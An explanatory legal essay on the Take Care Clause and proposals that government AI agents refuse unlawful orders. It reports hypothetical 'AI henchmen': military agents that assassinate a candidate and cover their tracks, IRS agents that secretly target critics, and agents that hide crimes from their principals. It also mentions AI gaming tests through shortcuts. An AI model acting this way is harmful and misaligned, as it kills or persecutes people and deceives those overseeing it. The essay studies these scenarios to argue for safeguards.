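# The Take Care Clause and whether government AI agents must follow the law

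## What does the Take Care Clause require of the president and of those who carry out orders?

The Take Care Clause, in Article II, Section 3 of the United States Constitution, requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". For two centuries, lawyers have cited it mostly in disputes over how far presidents control the officials beneath them and whether presidents may leave a statute unenforced. Scholars at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organization, and elsewhere have recently argued that AI agents working for the executive branch should refuse unlawful orders, and they cite the president's duty as one reason. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through a computer on someone's behalf, with little step-by-step direction. This section first covers what the clause requires of a president and what soldiers and civil servants may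 do today when an order is illegal.

### The wording

Under the Take Care Clause, the president "shall" see that the laws are faithfully executed. Blackman (2015), in *The Text of the "Take Care" Clause*, contrasts this duty with the discretion that the Constitution gives the president elsewhere. A president may adjourn a deadlocked Congress to whatever time he "shall think proper", but has no such latitude about whether to see the laws executed. The drafting history supports this reading. James Wilson and John Rutledge each proposed a version that bound the president only "to the best of his ability", and the drafting committee dropped those words, as John Yoo recounts in the Heritage Foundation's *The Take Care Clause* (2025). This history is limited evidence, however, because the framers left almost no record of what they thought the clause was for, as Goldsmith and Manning point out in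 *The Protean Take Care Clause* (2016).

The Take Care Clause requires the president to supervise. He must see that the laws "be executed", which means executed by other people, according to the annotated Constitution in Justia's *The President as Law Enforcer*. In 1831, Attorney General Roger Taney explained what this meant in practice. A federal prosecutor was trying to confiscate jewels that a thief had stolen from the Princess of Orange, and President Andrew Jackson wanted to know whether he could stop the case. Justia's *Power and Duty of the President in Relation to Subordinate Executive Officers* reproduces Taney's answer that Jackson could order the prosecutor to drop it. If the prosecutor refused, the case would go on until Jackson replaced him, because a president cannot give the order to the court himself.

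"Faithfully" is harder to interpret because the clause does not specify what the president must be faithful to. Samuel Johnson's dictionary, the leading one of the founding era, gives "strict adherence to duty and allegiance". Goldsmith and Manning guess that the word means fidelity to the laws themselves, though they note that "faithfully observed" would have expressed this better. The word also appears in the president's oath to "faithfully execute the Office". An article by Andrew Kent, Ethan Leib and Jed Shugerman, as summarized in Law & Liberty's *Our Fiduciary President*, reads the two passages together as limits on misuse of office. All of these readings rule out deliberately twisting a statute, but they don't settle whose interpretation should prevail when a president and a subordinate honestly disagree about an ambiguous one.

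"The Laws" in the clause certainly include statutes the president dislikes. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 had denied the king any power to suspend laws without Parliament's consent, and many scholars think the American clause carries that ban forward. Scholars disagree about whether "the Laws" also include the Constitution, and the Supreme Court has never resolved the question. Some say no, because another part of the Constitution lists "this Constitution", "Laws" and "Treaties" separately. Others reply that it would be odd to make the president responsible for statutes but not for the document that authorizes them. The second view is probably better. The answer matters little for unlawful orders, because the president separately swears to "preserve, protect and defend the Constitution".

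### Duty or power?

Mary Cheh, a law professor whom Goldsmith and Manning quote, wrote that the wording plainly places a duty on the president and is "not a source of power per se". Many academics share her view. The Supreme Court has often read the clause as granting power too, on the old principle that whoever imposes a duty also grants the power needed to perform it. In *In re Neagle* (1890), a deputy marshal had shot a man who was threatening a Supreme Court justice. No statute authorized marshals to act as bodyguards, but the Court found the authority in the president's duty to see the laws executed. It has used similar reasoning to let presidents fire officials.

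The founders did not clearly distinguish the president's power to execute the law from the duty to do so either. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist* of the president's "power" of faithfully executing the law. Two Heritage Foundation essays on the clause interpret this evidence differently. The earlier essay, *Take Care Clause*, describes Hamilton as one of a few who confused the power with the duty. In the later one, Yoo thinks founders like Hamilton saw both in the clause.

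The disagreement matters less for unlawful orders than it seems to. A power that exists only to let the president perform a duty cannot sensibly include violating it. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War without a statute authorizing it, his lawyers invoked the clause. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court cited the clause against him, reasoning that a president charged with executing laws is not a lawmaker. Even Yoo, who defends broad presidential power, writes in the Heritage Foundation essay that presidents must not break federal laws while executing others and cannot order subordinates to do so.

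### When an order and a statute conflict

*Kendall v. United States ex rel. Stokes* (1838) is the leading case on an official who claims to answer to the president and not to a statute. Mail contractors had claimed money for extra services. One postmaster general credited them with it, and his successor, Amos Kendall, took the credits back. In 1836 Congress passed an act directing the solicitor of the Treasury to decide what the government owed and Kendall to credit that sum. The solicitor decided on about $161,564. Kendall credited $122,101 and withheld the rest. The contractors appealed to President Jackson, who referred the question back to Congress, and the Senate concluded that Kendall should comply.

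Kendall still did not comply, so the contractors went to court for a writ of mandamus, an order compelling an official to perform a legal duty. Kendall's lawyers argued that a postmaster general takes direction only from the president, because the duty to take care that the laws be executed belongs to the president. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument because it would give the president a "dispensing power", the old royal claim to excuse people from obeying statutes, and would turn a duty to see laws executed into "a power to forbid their execution". The Court added, in a passage that Justia quotes, that when Congress validly assigns an officer a task, the officer's duty is "subject to the control of the law" and not to the president's direction.

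The holding in *Kendall* is narrower than the Court's language, because crediting a fixed sum to an account left Kendall nothing to decide. The Court called it a "mere ministerial act". In *Decatur v. Paulding* (1840), the Court later refused a naval widow a similar order over her pension, observing that a department head's duties are generally not ministerial. *Kendall* is therefore firm authority where a statute leaves no discretion, but much weaker authority for most government work.

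An officer who obeys an unlawful order can also owe damages. In 1799, during hostilities with France, Congress allowed the navy to stop American ships sailing *to* French ports. The secretary of the navy sent his captains a copy of the act along with instructions to catch ships sailing *to or from* those ports, which would have made the law far harder to evade. Captain George Little of the frigate *Boston* seized the *Flying Fish*, which was on its way from a French port and turned out to be Danish, and the owner sued. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Little v. Barreme* (1804), Chief Justice John Marshall admitted that he had at first wanted to excuse the captain because armies and navies depend on obedience, but his colleagues changed his mind. He wrote that instructions could not "legalize an act which, without those instructions, would have been a plain trespass", and Little owed damages.

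Officers today have immunity defenses that Little lacked, but they can still be held personally liable. *Collateral Accountability* (Smith 2026) describes states filing damages suits against federal officers who violate constitutional rights.

Neither case establishes that every unlawful order breaches the Take Care Clause. *Asked and Answered* (Kinkopf 2016) reads *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) to mean that a president who misjudges how much power a statute gives has not thereby violated the Constitution. Kinkopf was defending one of President Obama's immigration programs, and the point covers good-faith error. The case for unfaithful execution is much stronger when a president knowingly gives an illegal order. Still, an order that exceeds a statute is ordinarily unlawful because of the statute, and the clause may add nothing.

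### How little the courts will enforce

Suppose a president does breach the duty. The courts have closed off most of the ways of making him perform it.

In 1867 Congress overrode President Andrew Johnson's veto and passed the Reconstruction Acts, which placed former Confederate states under military commanders. Mississippi thought the acts unconstitutional and asked the U.S. Supreme Court to stop Johnson and the general commanding the district from carrying them out. Although Johnson had opposed the acts, he defended his duty to execute them. The Court declined Mississippi's request in *State of Mississippi v. Johnson*. Wilson (2022), in *Mississippi v. Johnson*, summarizes the holding as a rule that courts cannot stop a president from enforcing an allegedly unconstitutional law. The Court distinguished duties like the one in *Kendall*, because executing the acts called for political judgment.

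In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death argued that using certain drugs for lethal injection violated federal drug law and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should step in. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges could not review the refusal. It reasoned that an agency cannot pursue every violation and has to weigh its resources and chances of success, much as a prosecutor does in deciding whom to charge. The Court also cited the Take Care Clause, on the theory that enforcement choices belong to the branch that has the duty to execute the laws.

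This is hard to reconcile with *Kendall*. If presidents may not dispense with a statute but may choose not to enforce it, at some point nonenforcement amounts to dispensing with the statute, and Goldsmith and Manning doubt that anyone can locate that point in a principled way. They imagine an FDA that decides not to pursue corn containing only traces of a toxin. That looks like a sensible use of a limited budget, and it is not obvious why announcing the policy in advance would make it unconstitutional. The Court could have addressed the problem in 2016, when it asked whether Obama's immigration program violated the clause, but the justices split evenly and left the question open.

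The last obstacle concerns who may sue. The Endangered Species Act let "any person" go to court over violations. Two members of Defenders of Wildlife used it to challenge a rule that exempted federally funded projects abroad. They had traveled to see the Nile crocodile and the Asian elephant and hoped to go again some day. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Court ruled that a vague intention to return was not an injury, and that Congress could not remove the injury requirement by giving everyone a right to sue. The Court said that letting the general public enforce the law against the executive would transfer the president's Take Care duty to the courts. Goldsmith and Manning find this unconvincing, with reason, because the president's duty to keep officials lawful could be a minimum to which Congress may add other checks. The Court has since based these limits on Article III,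 which governs the judiciary, but they remain in force.

Courts will sometimes command a subordinate or make one pay damages, but they will rarely command the president. Whether the executive branch follows the law therefore depends heavily on the people who receive the president's orders.

### Soldiers

Military law requires service members to obey only lawful orders. *Refusing Unlawful Orders*, a fact sheet from the Project On Government Oversight, explains that disobeying an order is a crime only if the order was lawful, and that service members who commit a crime by obeying an unlawful order cannot use the order as a defense. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual also requires them to refuse "clearly illegal orders to commit violations of the law of war", such as orders to fire on the shipwrecked.

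In November 2025, six members of Congress, all veterans of the military or the intelligence services, summarized this in a video. According to the transcript in Reason (2025), they told service members "You can refuse illegal orders" and then "You must refuse illegal orders." President Trump called it sedition. The lawmakers had a sound legal basis for what they said, but "can" and "must" differ greatly in scope.

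*The Burden That Should Not Be Theirs* (VanLandingham, 2026) explains that military law presumes an order is lawful if it comes from a proper authority and relates to a military duty. A soldier who refuses an order because it seems illegal risks a court-martial, where a military judge decides whether the order was lawful. Soldiers have a duty to refuse only if they know the order is unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would know it. In practice, this duty covers orders to commit crimes, such as killing a sleeping detainee.

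VanLandingham, a former Air Force lawyer, applies this to a hypothetical invasion of Greenland without congressional approval. The order would violate the Constitution, but strikes on enemy troops in an unauthorized war are not murder, so soldiers who obeyed would commit no crime and would have no duty to refuse. When an Army captain brought a similar challenge to the campaign against the Islamic State, a federal court told him in 2016 that there was "no right, let alone a duty, to disobey military orders" merely because one questions whether Congress authorized the operation. Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, notes that officers have a clear rule for manifestly unlawful orders but no comparable rule for lawful orders that raise constitutional concerns.

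### Civil servants

Civilian employees have a broader right to refuse orders but a less definite duty to do so. Under 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(9)(D), an agency may not punish an employee for refusing an order that would "require the individual to violate a law, rule, or regulation". According to a 2017 House report, Congress enacted the first version of this protection in 1989 to reject the maxim "obey first, grieve later", but employees had seldom invoked the protection.

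That version covered only orders to violate "a law". Timothy Rainey, a State Department employee, claimed that the department had taken away some of his duties after he refused an order that would have broken a regulation. *Refusing Order to Violate Rule or Regulation is Not Protected Whistleblower Activity* (FEDmanager) reports that the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employment appeals, ruled that the statute did not protect him. An appeals court agreed. Congress responded with the Follow the Rules Act of 2017, which extended the protection to orders to violate rules and regulations. *Do you have to obey now grieve later* (Roth, 2019) explains that the act allowed employees to take such cases to the MSPB.

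*When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?* (Gotbaum and O'Keefe, 2026), a September article for the Brookings Institution, takes the act to mean that nobody can compel public servants to obey illegal orders. They do have that right, but the act's practical effect is more modest. According to FedSmith's *Follow Rules Act Broadens Whistleblower Protections* (2017), bosses may still retaliate, and the employee then has a defense to raise. The order must directly conflict with a law, rule or regulation, so disagreement with a policy is not enough. The quoted words also contain no exception for an employee who sincerely misreads the law. Gotbaum and O'Keefe stress that the MSPB, not the employee, ultimately decides.

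The defense also takes longer than many people can wait. Reinstatement can take months, according to Brookings' *The third option for federal employees faced with illegal orders* (2025), an earlier article on the same right. That article offered some reassurance because the president needed good cause to remove the leaders of the MSPB and of the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates complaints. Since then, the Supreme Court has ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that, with few exceptions, presidents may fire the heads of independent agencies at will. Gotbaum and O'Keefe are right that the ruling gives no official a right to order illegal acts. But it presumably makes the leaders of both bodies easier to replace, and they report that the administration has already weakened both bodies. In 2026, Trump also signed an order stripping certain "policy" employees of job protections, according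 to Law360's *Trump Signs Order Stripping 'Policy' Employee Protections*.

Most federal employees have never heard of the act. Gotbaum and O'Keefe describe Social Security staff who kept giving the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, access to records after a court had forbidden it, many of them because they feared losing their jobs. Brian Driscoll, however, refused an order when he was acting director of the FBI, declining to fire agents merely for investigating the January 6 rioters.

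### The oath and the criminal law

Section 2302 doesn't require anyone to refuse an illegal order. Gotbaum and O'Keefe, writing for Brookings, base a duty to refuse on the oath in 5 U.S.C. 3331, which civil servants and military officers take on entering office. Those who take it swear to "support and defend the Constitution" and to "well and faithfully discharge the duties of the office". The section exempts the president, who has a separate oath, and the text contains no promise to obey him. Enlisted soldiers do promise to obey the president's orders, subject to military law. Gotbaum and O'Keefe conclude that an employee who receives an illegal order "arguably must" refuse it. The hedge is fair, because "faithfully" is as vague in the oath as it is in the Take Care Clause, and the oath provides no procedure for deciding which orders are illegal.

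Criminal statutes are more definite. When the White House refused to comply with Congress's demands for documents and testimony during the 2019 impeachment inquiry, Government Executive's *How Trump's Defiance of Impeachment Probe Could Leave Federal Employees Criminally Liable* (2019) warned staff that they might be prosecuted for following the White House's lead. The Center for American Progress' *Federal Personnel Face the Risk of Substantial Legal Liability* (2026) similarly warns that employees who impede state elections might be prosecuted under state as well as federal law.

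The Take Care Clause itself binds only the president. The duties and protections of those who carry out orders come from other laws. A soldier must refuse to shoot a prisoner because military law makes the killing a crime, and a civil servant may refuse to release protected records because Congress has forbidden the agency to retaliate. Even in *Kendall*, where the Court came closest to saying that a subordinate's duty was not subject to the president's direction, the duty came from the 1836 act. The Court's reading of the clause meant only that the president's own obligation could not excuse disobeying the act.

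## How does the argument get from the president's duty to AI agents that refuse unlawful orders?

The laws that let soldiers and civil servants refuse illegal orders, or punish them for obeying, apply only to people. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues start from that gap and argue that developers should design AI agents for high-stakes work, especially in government, to refuse to break the law. Their case relies very little on the Take Care Clause. A fuller argument from the clause is possible, but it needs a premise that they never defend.

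### Law-following AI and AI henchmen

A loyal AI agent consistently follows the instructions and serves the interests of its principal, the person or office it acts for. Its developer still has to decide what the agent does when an instruction is illegal, or when the quickest way to reach a lawful goal is illegal. A law-following AI refuses to break the law, while an "AI henchman" (the paper's term) breaks it whenever doing so serves the principal on balance.

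A henchman would be selective about which laws it broke. The paper compares it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would be far worse than arriving late. It would avoid crimes that might get its principal into trouble, and it might hide others even from the principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them.

The proposal is narrower than its name suggests. It focuses mainly on central parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law, and it leaves open whether an agent may sometimes take a legally risky action. Language models can already read laws as written and reason about them, so the proposal does not call for engineers to translate statutes into code, which many earlier writers assumed would be necessary.

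But AI agents currently have no legal duties. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, remark that telling an AI to follow the law is now a bit like telling a cow to. They want the law to treat AI agents as "legal actors", which means it would attribute an agent's actions to the agent itself and impose duties on it, without necessarily giving it rights. The law already separates rights from duties in the other direction for children, who have rights but fewer duties than adults. *Law-Following AI* imagines a knife that could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, and says it seems reasonable to require the knife to do so.

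*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes two criticisms of this part of the proposal that participants raised at the workshop in Cambridge. Some thought that talk of "legal actors" diverts attention from the companies that build the systems. Others thought that duties without rights would be unworkable, because a fair hearing on whether an agent broke the law might require giving it a lawyer and an appeal. The organizers largely accept the second criticism. For government work, a rule barring agencies from using agents that fail a test of lawful behavior may avoid this problem, because it wouldn't require putting an agent on trial.

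### How the authors use the clause

*Law-Following AI*, a 73-page paper, discusses the Take Care Clause in one sentence, on page 98. There, the paper argues that the law does not rely only on punishment to keep powerful institutions lawful. For example, the law grants corporate charters only for lawful purposes. It builds similar safeguards into government, including the president's duty under the clause, soldiers' duty to disobey some orders, civil servants' right to refuse, impeachment, and the rules that keep most convicted felons out of the FBI and the armed forces. The paper argues that if we don't trust lawbreakers with this kind of power, we shouldn't trust lawless AI agents with it either.

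O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also mention the clause in a single sentence, alongside the president's oath. They use it to support the claim that public servants must obey the law, not merely accept the consequences of breaking it. In both pieces the clause is an example of a general pattern, and removing it would not weaken the argument much.

### The argument in full

The steps below are a reconstruction. O'Keefe and his coauthors have not published the argument in this form.

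1. The president must take care that the laws be faithfully executed. *The authors state this.*
2. The president can do so only through agents. *The authors state that governments act only through human agents.*
3. The president's duty therefore covers the kind of agents he uses. A president who knowingly fills the government with agents that will break the law on request violates it. *The reconstruction adds this step.*
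4. Legal duty, conscience and fear of punishment keep human agents within the law. *The authors state this.*
5. An AI agent built only to obey has none of these restraints by default. *The authors state this.*
6. A president who gives government work to AI agents must therefore make sure that their design supplies the missing restraint. *The authors want the same design, but they argue for it from the danger of abuse. The reconstruction derives it from the president's duty.*

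The president's dependence on agents is hard to dispute. According to Justia, most orders from department heads don't mention the president, including orders that carry out powers a statute gave him.

The claim that the duty covers the choice of agents has some historical support. Robert Natelson, a scholar whom the Heritage Foundation cites, explains that "take care" was a term of art at the founding, found in documents that officials used to assign tasks to agents. Someone who must take care that an agent does a job properly presumably must also choose the agent with some care. But presidents have always appointed some people of doubtful character, and few lawyers would say that each of those appointments breached the Constitution. So the argument works best in the extreme case where a president knows that his agents will carry out any order.

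*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter 2026) gives the fullest account of the restraints that AI agents lack. A human subordinate who refuses an unlawful order has some protection against being fired, while one who obeys may face prosecution under a later president. Human subordinates also have moral and political commitments of their own. O'Keefe and colleagues see no reason to expect any of these restraints in AI agents unless the law requires something similar. Developers have already taken some steps in this direction, however. O'Keefe and colleagues note that OpenAI's published rules for its models included an instruction to comply with applicable laws.

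In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) considers whether the government could instead punish AI agents that break the law, by disabling them or confiscating their assets. He doubts that developers would want to build in such penalties, and nobody knows whether the threat would deter an AI. The alternative is an agent that treats the law as a standard for its own conduct, with or without penalties, which the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called the "internal point of view". Kolt thinks this attitude would be highly desirable in an AI but very hard to produce, partly because AI agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a test without achieving its purpose.

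Even if all this is right, the government could keep AI agents out of sensitive jobs instead of designing them to refuse unlawful orders. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on when it should, but they are skeptical of broad restrictions. They expect AI agents to improve public services, and they think officials may need trusted AI to oversee other AI and to keep up with foreign competitors. These are sensible policy reasons, but none comes from the Take Care Clause, which a president would satisfy just as well by leaving the work to human officials.

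### Assassination by AI agents

In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that presidents are immune from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional authority. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor described a president ordering the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival. O'Keefe and colleagues adapt her example to AI agents.

Their version takes place in 2032. President Palmer is losing to Senator Stephens in several swing states but would do better against Stephens's running mate. AI advisers can pass the president's orders directly down the chain of command, a system meant to preserve presidential control if nobody can reach the secretary of defense in a crisis. Palmer secretly uses one of them to order a team of military AI agents, "Cyber SEAL Team Six", to kill Stephens. The agents study his travel plans and learn that his self-driving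 campaign bus will cross the Mackinac Bridge in Michigan. They take control of the bus and steer it off the bridge, killing everyone on board. They hide their role by routing their messages through anonymous relays and imitating the coding style of foreign hackers.

A human team would have had a clear duty to refuse an order to commit murder. Its members would also have had to worry about prison, even if the president did not. Lawyers disagree about whether the Court's ruling protects a president who gives such an order. The authors reply that a president might give it anyway if the immunity looked plausible enough.

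The example strongly supports the claim that obedient AI agents remove a safeguard. It gives much less support to an argument from the Take Care Clause. Palmer has certainly not executed the laws faithfully, but the military murder statute and the law of war make the order illegal. A law-following agent would need only those laws to determine that it should refuse.

### Tax audits without a record

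O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also imagine AI henchmen at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that pick the president's political opponents for audits. The IRS cannot audit everyone, so it routinely chooses whom to audit, and each audit might look justified on its own. Auditing people to punish them for their politics violates the First Amendment, but a taxpayer who sues has to show that politics was the reason. AI henchmen might leave no record of a conscious decision to discriminate, so the taxpayer would have little evidence to bring to court.

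This case is harder for a law-following agent than the assassination. An order to audit the president's critics is obviously illegal, but an agent told to audit people who gave to certain charities may have no way of knowing that an official chose those charities because the president's critics support them. Refusal would then depend on whether the agent can ask why and gets an honest answer.

Auditing one's enemies is also a better case for the Take Care Clause. Some scholars read "faithfully" as forbidding officials to misuse their office for private ends, and these audits fit that description well. Courts usually leave enforcement choices to the executive, so a duty to make those choices in good faith would add more here than it does to a murder statute. But the First Amendment already forbids these audits, so the clause would matter more if an official used audits to settle a purely personal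 grudge.

### Does the clause bind the AI or its developer?

The Take Care Clause binds only the president, not AI agents or the private companies that sell them to the government. The argument can therefore show at most that a president should not deploy AI agents that would obey unlawful orders; it cannot show that OpenAI or any other developer has a constitutional duty to build agents that follow the law.

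The clause also does not specify a method. A president could take care by having human officials approve every serious action or by keeping detailed logs. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a workshop that discussed a similar issue in the law of war, which mostly regulates the use of weapons and only occasionally their design. Biological weapons are an exception because no army can aim them only at soldiers. An AI henchman, by contrast, could do lawful work for years. The workshop write-up suggests that design rules make most sense where rules about use cannot secure compliance, for instance because the system acts with little supervision. This is the best reply available to a defender of the argument, because a president who relies on checking agents one by one is not taking much care if thousands of them act faster than any official can check.

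Another difficulty is that the argument makes the president responsible for installing a safeguard against the president's own illegal orders. A conscientious president might do it, but a president who wants henchmen will not, and the argument is most needed for that president.

### Can a duty that courts rarely enforce support a design rule?

A citizen who asked a judge to order the president to use only law-following agents would almost certainly lose, if only for lack of a personal injury. *Faithful Execution Where Administrative Law Meets the Constitution* (2019) presents a more demanding view, in which judges must decide whether a president has "faithfully" used the discretion that statutes allow. The Supreme Court has not adopted this view. Even if it did, judges would be reviewing particular decisions, and they would have to extend that review to rule on how software is designed.

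Weak enforcement strengthens the practical case for building restraint into AI agents beforehand. O'Keefe and colleagues make this point about government generally, since officials have so many immunities that lawsuits afterwards do little to deter them. In their 2026 article, they warn that AI agents could make the problem worse by finishing an illegal operation before a court can stop it. But Congress would still have to require that restraint through legislation, or a president would have to adopt it as policy.

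### Would other laws do the work?

Most of the argument does not depend on the Take Care Clause. Constitutional limits apply to the government whatever tools it uses, so a search that would violate the Fourth Amendment if an FBI agent did it also violates the amendment if the FBI's software does it. Due process likewise applies when the government uses software to take away someone's benefits or liberty. It is a federal crime to willfully deprive people of their constitutional rights, and an official who orders an AI agent to do so can still be guilty. These laws cover most of what a law-following agent should refuse to do.

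They have the same gap as the clause, however, because they penalize people, and an AI agent takes no oath and cannot go to prison. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a state prisoner who must take medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. To punish him for disrespect, the warden forges a doctor's note stopping the medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden for damages, and the state will probably pay. If the warden is an AI agent, it is not a "person" he can sue. He also cannot recover damages from the medical staff, because they were deceived, or from the state, because it has immunity.

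The warden works for a state, so the president's duty has no bearing on this example. Yet it is among the paper's most persuasive examples, which is good evidence that the paper's case for law-following AI doesn't depend on the clause. In the federal government, the clause matters mainly for assigning responsibility. When no human subordinate carried out an illegal order, there may be nobody below the president to blame, and the clause makes it harder for him to say that the machines were not his concern.

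### Perfect enforcement

The Take Care Clause can also support a very different kind of AI agent. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture at the University of Toledo, Rozenshtein (2025) asks what happens to the clause once AI can detect every violation of the law. Agencies have always had to choose which cases to pursue because they lacked the staff for all of them. Rozenshtein imagines a president who directs the Department of Homeland Security to build a single AI system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and automatically starts a case against each person, while immigration officers simply carry out its instructions.

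Such a president could say that the clause permits this because he is only being thorough. He could even say that the clause requires it, because Congress wrote the laws and a president who no longer lacks resources has no excuse for leaving any of them unenforced. Rozenshtein presents both claims as dangers, not as readings he favors.

The claim that the clause permits total enforcement is fairly strong, because diligence alone could hardly breach a duty to execute the laws. The claim that the clause requires total enforcement is weaker. Rozenshtein points out that Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook minor cases, so enforcing everything would punish people more severely than Congress intended, which is a questionable way to be faithful to a statute. The claim still has some force because courts have excused nonenforcement partly on the ground that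 agencies have limited resources. If that excuse disappears, a decision not to enforce looks more like the power to dispense with statutes that the Supreme Court rejected in *Kendall*. Kolt also warns that perfect enforcement could stop people from changing bad laws, since anyone who broke a law to challenge it might face penalties before a court heard the challenge.

A law-following AI agent must refuse to act illegally itself, but it does not have to enforce every law against other people. In Rozenshtein's immigration example, such an agent would refuse to invent evidence or ignore a court order. If an official told it to leave a particular family alone, it would normally comply, because declining to bring a case is usually lawful. But it would also comply if the president told it to pursue every visa overstay, provided that each step was legal, so law-following design offers little protection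 against perfect enforcement.

The two demands overlap when a statute orders the government to act. O'Keefe and colleagues count failing to do what the law requires as a violation. Amos Kendall broke the law by failing to credit the mail contractors, so an AI agent in his office would have had to refuse an instruction to withhold the money.

Law-following agents could also be too rigid. O'Keefe and colleagues report that participants at the Cambridge workshop compared agents that automatically comply with the law to perfect enforcement, because both could give force to rules that people have long ignored. They reply that law-following agents probably should not obey every law perfectly. The worry is weaker for government agents, because their excessive caution mostly hampers the agency that uses them, while excessive enforcement falls on the public. But a benefits office whose agents refused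 to act over every minor irregularity would hurt the people waiting for their payments.

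## Could Congress require law-following agents without taking power from the president?

A president who wants AI agents that would follow illegal orders will not adopt a rule against them, so the rule would have to come from Congress. Congress could pass a law-following mandate, a statute that would let the executive branch use certain AI agents only after showing that they follow the law. Whether the Constitution allows this depends on how much control over the executive branch belongs to the president alone.

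### Two ways to write the law

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose using Congress's control over spending. The government needs money from Congress to buy and run AI agents, so Congress could provide it on the condition that agencies prove their agents pass a law-following test before deploying them. Congress would define "law-following" and choose the test. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan feel strongly about this requirement only for the government's most coercive domestic powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and incarceration. An agent that designs leaflets for national parks might not need to pass.

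O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that Congress also approve some AI systems one at a time. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. By default, agencies could not use AI for these purposes, although Congress would exempt testing, and probably also narrow AI systems that are unlikely to replace many civil servants. To deploy any other system for these purposes, the president would send Congress a detailed plan covering the system's design, its test results, who may operate it and for what purposes. After negotiating changes, Congress would vote on a statute permitting that one system. Officials who willfully violated the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, and so would vendors who willfully helped them.

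O'Keefe's reason is that an AI system can do great harm without breaking the law. He imagines one that combines lawfully collected data from many agencies, looks for crimes, obtains warrants and recommends people for prosecution. It would probably find thousands of real crimes. A malicious government could aim it only at its opponents, who would have the same difficulty proving it as the audited taxpayers. Congress cannot foresee every system like this, but it can examine a particular one, much as senators examine a nominee's character.

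The plan is more demanding than the comparison with Senate confirmation suggests. A nominee needs only the Senate's approval, while each AI system would need the approval of both houses and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A quicker version that let one house or a committee rule on each system would probably be unconstitutional, because in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a procedure that let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision. Using ordinary legislation avoids that problem.

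A president could veto either law, and Rozenshtein finds it very hard to imagine a veto-proof majority for limits on presidential power. The spending condition is more likely to become law, because a president who vetoed it would also veto the money. Approving systems one by one depends more on a functioning Congress. O'Keefe admits that Congress is gridlocked and suggests giving it an office of AI experts, with separate staff for the majority and the minority. But experts cannot make the parties agree, and under his plan a deadlocked Congress would block every new system in the protected areas.

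### What the president controls

According to unitary executive theory, all federal executive power belongs to the president, who must be able to control everyone who exercises it. Its supporters rely on two passages in Article II. The Vesting Clause gives "the executive Power" to "a President", in the singular. The Take Care Clause makes the president responsible for the execution of the laws, and he would have difficulty meeting that responsibility through subordinates he does not trust and cannot fire. Courts have tested the theory mainly in disputes over the president's power to fire officials.

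President Woodrow Wilson fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that an 1876 statute required. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court sided with the president, reasoning that because he must take care that the laws are executed, he must be able to remove people for whom he can no longer be responsible. The Court changed direction in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed this only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died, and his executor sued for his back pay. The Court upheld the restriction because it thought the commission's work resembled that of a legislature or a court.

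In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed similar protection for an independent counsel who investigated senior officials, because it decided that the protection did not interfere too much with the president's use of executive power. By 2020, the justices had become much more sympathetic to presidents, and in *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* they struck down job protection for an official who ran an agency alone.

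In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The Supreme Court upheld her removal and overruled *Humphrey's Executor* in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the executive branch would lose its unity if the president's assistants "could exercise his power against his wishes". The majority left open whether the Federal Reserve is different. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Take Care Clause "speaks of duty, not power", but a statute requiring law-following AI agents would have to be constitutional under the majority's reading.

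### Would a refusing agent escape the president's control?

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open whether a mandate would be constitutional, because it might intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law. They see good arguments that it would not, but want those arguments to be "airtight" because the current Court is receptive to broad claims of executive power. In an interview with Goldsmith, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Rozenshtein also said that Congress's power to require law-following AI raises constitutional questions, but did not specify them. The objections below about control and military command are reconstructed from Article II and *Slaughter*, not taken from published criticisms of the proposal.

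Suppose the president tells an AI agent at the Justice Department to open an investigation, and the agent refuses because it classifies the investigation as illegal. Whether to investigate is an executive decision, but the agent has prevented the president from making it. He can replace a commissioner who resists him with someone who agrees with him, but replacing the agent would not help, because the mandate would require every permitted agent to refuse the same order. On this view, Congress would have imposed its own conditions on the whole workforce, which intrudes more on the president's power than giving five commissioners job security.

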